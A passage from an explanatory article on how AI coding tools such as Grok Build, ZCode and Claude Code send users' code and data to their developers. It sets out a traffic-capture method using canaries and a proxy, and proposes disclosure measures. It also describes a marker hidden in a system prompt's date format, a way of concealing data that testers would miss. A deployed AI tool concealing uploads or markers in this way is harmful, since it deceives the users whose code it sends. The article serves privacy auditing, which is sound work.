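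In its tests, cereblab withdrew an early conclusion that Grok Build's large uploads had failed. A monitoring tool had shown less than 1 MB leaving the Grok Build process, but a separate process was sending the uploads, and some went straight to Google's storage servers without passing through xAI's address. The folder of waiting uploads couldn't show whether they had succeeded, because it empties both when an upload succeeds and when the program gives up. A tester should therefore monitor all of the computer's traffic, not just one process or address.

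cereblab's comparison with other tools, as The Hacker News reports, found no repository uploads from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini's command-line program sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

### Switches on the developer's side

The uploads stopped on 13 July. cereblab ran the same version of Grok Build six more times and saw none. xAI had changed a setting on its own server to disable project uploads, without issuing an update. Another programmer reported receiving the same setting.

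Six clean runs are weak evidence on their own. A program that uploaded in 39% of sessions would still pass all six tests about one time in 20, and it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The changed setting in the server's reply is better evidence.

However, a company can reverse a change on its server just as easily. A separate analysis of version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program, disabled only by a setting on the server. Anyone who relied on a capture from 14 July would have been trusting xAI not to change that setting.

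xAI's public response came in several parts. The company said it never stores code from business customers with zero data retention. It told other users to run the command `/privacy`, which turns off retention and deletes data already sent. cereblab captured traffic with that option on and found that it limited what xAI keeps and did not block what the program sends. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded.

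xAI published the program's source code on 15 July. It said in a statement, quoted in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026), that it had stopped retaining users' data by default from 12 July. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error.

Musk said that retaining "some amount of data" helps with debugging. Gergely replies in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Git history and files containing secrets don't help with that. This is a little too strong, because an engineer who has the whole project can rerun a failed task. But most sessions don't fail, and a developer could ask for the project after a failure.

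xAI hasn't said why it uploaded whole projects by default, how long it kept them or how many people it affected. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* adds that nobody outside knows whether anyone opened the files, or how customers could confirm the deletion. The Hacker News advises users to replace any password or key that Grok Build could have sent, including those that exist only in the history.

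### A procedure for testing a tool

cereblab's method works for any assistant whose traffic a proxy can decrypt. The tester needs an invented project and a spare user account with no real credentials in it. One user watched Grok Build upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos after starting it in their home folder, according to a report that Willison quotes.

The tester lists the documented flows and writes down what starts each one, what it should carry, where it should go and which switch stops it. Any traffic that isn't on the list needs an explanation.

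**Baseline capture.** The tester leaves every setting at its default and runs a few fixed tasks, including one that tells the assistant to read nothing. Each file has its own canary, so a match identifies the file. A canary in a file that an earlier change deleted is also useful, because that canary can reach the developer only through the version history.

The tester changes one switch at a time, starting each run from the same state and repeating the same tasks. A Grok Build user called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's write-up, reported that two settings in the program's configuration file did nothing, then withdrew the claim because leftover environment variables had been overriding the file. In a clean environment, both settings worked. wetlink also found that a local setting that blocks project uploads still worked when other settings were set to force uploads on.

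Tests can compare the bytes an agent sends and the destinations it contacts in different runs. A 10% difference in bytes means little, because model traffic varies with the model's answers. A new destination, or a large upload during a task that needed no files, matters much more. *What data do coding agents send and where to*, by the security vendor Chaser Systems, counted requests and bytes for each destination across seven coding agents. Where possible, the company ran each agent with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but the telemetry servers blocked. The blocked run can show whether the agent keeps working and whether it tries another route.

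The tester should repeat the tests after updates, because many of these tools update themselves and a new version can change what a setting does. The tester should also repeat the baseline at the end of each session, in case the developer changed something on its server in the meantime.

For the freelance programmer's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's documentation predicts the following results.

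| Run | Setting | Task | What the capture should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defaults | Reply "OK" and read nothing | The prompt, usage metrics, and no canary from an unopened file |
| 2 | Defaults | Correct one line in one file | That file's canary, in traffic to the model only |
| 3 | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` | Same as run 2 | No metrics; model traffic much as before |
| 4 | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1` | Same as run 2, then fetch a web page | Traffic to the model, the hostname check and the page itself |
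| 5 | Defaults | Same as run 2 | The same as run 2 |

An extra run could check that `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` turns telemetry off too.

Testers who can't use a proxy can record requests inside the program. Zechner (2025) added a little code to Claude Code that copied each request and response to a file. The session records that Claude Code saves on the user's disk are no substitute because, as Zechner points out, they omit the system prompt, the list of tools and the requests to Haiku, a smaller model.

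Operators can test the controls more easily because they can monitor the traffic from all their staff's computers at once. Smith (2026), in *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo*, advises companies to treat coding assistants as privileged applications and to scrutinise their network activity and default settings before deploying them.

### What a capture can't show

A traffic capture can't show what happens on the developer's servers, including whether the developer stores the data, trains on it, lets staff read it or deletes it. If the developer starts analysing its existing inference traffic for a new purpose, the data leaving the user's machine need not change, so a capture may not reveal the new use.

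Captures also cover only the account, country and moment of the test. A developer may collect data from one user in 100, or only from some plans, so seeing an upload is much more informative than not seeing one.

Data can also be hidden in traffic that the tester expects to see. Anthropic hid a marker in Claude Code's system prompt to combat account resale and the copying of its models. The marker was encoded in the choice of apostrophe and date format in the line that gives the model the date (thereallo, 2026). It needed no extra request and hardly changed the size of the prompt, so a tester comparing byte counts and destinations would have missed it.

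Schmalbach reports in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the marker also appeared only when the user had pointed Claude Code at an address other than Anthropic's. thereallo's set-up used the normal address, so it would have produced an ordinary date, and the marker could be discovered from such a machine only by reading the program's code. thereallo thought Anthropic's aim made sense and called the method weird, not malicious.

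### ZCode and the archive its owner couldn't open

Two months after the Grok Build case, a Chinese programmer found a similar upload in ZCode, a desktop coding assistant from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The upload would have been hard to expose with a proxy. In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) investigated it by examining the files on disk and taking the program apart.

ferstar was clearing disk space and came across a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's folder. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), a list stored with it showed that it contained a snapshot of one of ferstar's commercial projects, with 42,411 files. Git's own data made up 86.6% of the snapshot, and current code and documents only about 13.4%. ZCode took such snapshots before each prompt and when a task ended, up to 62 times in one session. When ferstar deleted the file, the program built a new one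 within half an hour.

The large archive never left ferstar's computer because 564 attempts to upload it failed, but those attempts leave little doubt that the program was trying to send it. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that a snapshot of a small public project, only about 15 KB, did reach Z.ai's storage. Another blogger, Feng Ruohang, wrote of seeing at least three files uploaded, according to *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026).

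ZCode encrypted each archive with a fresh key, then encrypted that key with a public key whose private key existed only on Z.ai's servers. Neither ferstar nor the program itself could decrypt the result. A tester searching captured traffic for a canary would have found only encrypted data, even after the proxy had removed the outer layer of encryption. The size, the destination and the list of files on disk were still visible. A tester could also capture the data inside the program before encryption, much as Zechner did with Claude Code.

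ferstar argued that if ZCode had made the snapshots so that users could restore earlier versions of their work, users would have held the key. Z.ai attributed the uploads to a feature that indexes a project and writes a guide to it, which was on by default at first. It initially said that its servers destroyed the data as soon as they had produced the guide. That is hard to reconcile with its later announcement that it had deleted the stored data.

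Stan points out that only Z.ai could say what it had received or whether the data was gone, because nobody else could read the files. Z.ai then brought in two outside bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, found no data in the storage area. The security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area.

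These checks show that one storage area was empty when the inspectors looked, but not whether anyone had copied or decrypted the files earlier. Z.ai promised to publish the full assessment, but TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted on 24 September that the reports and any history of access or decryption were still undisclosed.

Z.ai removed the upload code in ZCode version 3.14.0 and published the program's source. ferstar confirmed the removal. Z.ai has since promised that nothing will go to the cloud unless the user starts the upload, according to IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token*.

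One public complaint proved less reliable than ferstar's analysis. Chengming Technology said that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal details. Three days later the company withdrew the claim, citing "wrong evidence" without explaining what was wrong with it, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*. A saved capture or file list would have let others judge both the accusation and the retraction.

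### Windows 11's record of coding agents

An operating system can report on AI tools too. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Xusheng Li, 2026) describes a Windows component with a built-in list of program names, including those of Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor. When a program with a listed name runs, the component sets a yes-or-no flag in a record. The record has flags for four command-line agents, five desktop agents and twelve broader categories of programming tools. Li found no prompts or code in the record, and the component appears to discard how long each program ran.

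Li tested this by copying an ordinary Windows program, renaming the copy `codex.exe` and running it. Windows recorded that Codex had run. The record is therefore only as accurate as the file name, and Microsoft could count people as Codex users when they have never used it.

According to ilsoftware.it's *Windows 11 sa quali agenti AI usi per programmare*, Li then found the record, labelled as optional, in the queue of data waiting to go to Microsoft. Li concluded that Windows uploads it. But the evidence shows only that the record was queued, as *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) points out, and cereblab's experience shows why that isn't enough to prove an upload. Li didn't capture an outgoing connection or repeat the test with optional data turned off. The network procedure could cover both missing steps, if Windows accepts the proxy's certificate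 for this traffic.

The feature was active on Li's own virtual machine, even though Li hadn't turned it on, but not on a fresh installation from Microsoft's public image, so two computers running Windows 11 may behave differently. Li also found the switch for optional data on in a clean installation, before changing any privacy setting.

Users of these three products had several settings that sounded as though they might stop an upload.

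| Product | Setting | What it controls | Did it stop the data from leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | "Improve the model" | Training | No |
| Grok Build | `/privacy` | Retention | No |
| Grok Build | `disable_codebase_upload` in a local file | Uploads of whole projects | Yes, in wetlink's test |
| ZCode | "Improve experience" | Training | No |
| ZCode | "Repository snapshot indexing" | Whether the server indexes a snapshot it has received | No |
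| Windows 11 | "Send optional diagnostic data" | Whether Windows sends optional data | Probably, but nobody has published a test |

Grok Build's only switch known to work was in a configuration file that most users would never have opened. The Vercel plug-in had the same fault, since the question it showed users covered only prompt text. A developer could avoid this by putting a single control that stops every optional upload next to the other controls, and by making sure its server can't override a user's "off".

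### What developers can publish

An outsider can test a claim only if it is specific. According to Microsoft's guide for organisations, optional data may include which programs a user launches. That arguably covers Li's finding, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that Windows looks for coding agents by name. Microsoft's list of required data names individual events. One reports whether the user is a developer, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it decides this, or whether the event is connected to the record that Li found. A useful list would give every event's name, fields, purpose, destination and retention period, and the setting that stops it.

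Microsoft also offers Diagnostic Data Viewer, which displays what Windows has recorded for sending. As of 22 November, nobody had publicly checked whether the coding-agent record appears in it. GitHub CLI similarly has a mode that prints telemetry without sending it. Either tool is useful only if it uses the same data as the real upload, which a tester can check by comparing its output with a capture.

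Programs can also show which of their settings is in force. At startup, the coding tool AtomCode prints whether its telemetry is on and, if it is off, the reason, such as the environment variable that turned it off. A line like that would have prevented wetlink's mistake about the configuration file.

Developers can also publish their redaction rules. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists the formats of the keys that its tool Paxel removes before anything leaves the user's machine (Y Combinator's *How we handle your data*). Paxel applies the rules when it extracts each piece of text and again just before the upload, and it is designed to block the upload if the second check fails. A tester can use the list to plant one fake key in each format and check whether any appear in the captured traffic. This would also answer the question that cereblab's unrealistic keys left open.

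Outsiders can read source code to find uploads that didn't occur during any capture. But the published code may not be the code that users run. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build* page, the company copies the code from an internal repository from time to time and records which internal version each copy came from. Outsiders can't see that repository, so they can't confirm the match. A reproducible build solves this because anyone can compile the published code and get exactly the file that the developer distributes. Both xAI and Z.ai also published their code without its development history, so outsiders can't see when programmers added the upload code or what reason they gave.

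These tests don't cover the server, so a developer that can change a program's behaviour remotely should publish a dated log of those changes, and the program should keep its own record of the settings it receives. With these records, Grok Build's users could have seen when the server first turned on project uploads and when it turned them off.

**Upload receipts** would help most with cases like ZCode's. For every upload, the program could write a line to a local file with the time, the destination, the size, a list of the files and the date on which the developer will delete them. The line could also include a digital fingerprint of the contents, so that the user can later prove which version was uploaded. ZCode could have let users read their own encrypted uploads by encrypting each archive's key twice, once for Z.ai and once for the user, which would have added a few hundred bytes.

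A dishonest program could omit uploads from its receipts, so testers would still need to compare the receipts with captured network traffic. But a missing entry would be evidence of concealment, which is harder for a company to explain away than a vague privacy policy.

Outside auditors can examine what captures can't show, such as who opened the stored files, whether copies went elsewhere and whether a training run used them. For that they need access logs that were already being kept before anything went wrong. Z.ai's inspectors came after the deletion, when there was little left to examine. An audit is much less useful to users if the developer publishes only its own summary, so the contract should require the full report to be published, except for anything the auditor decides to withhold for security reasons.
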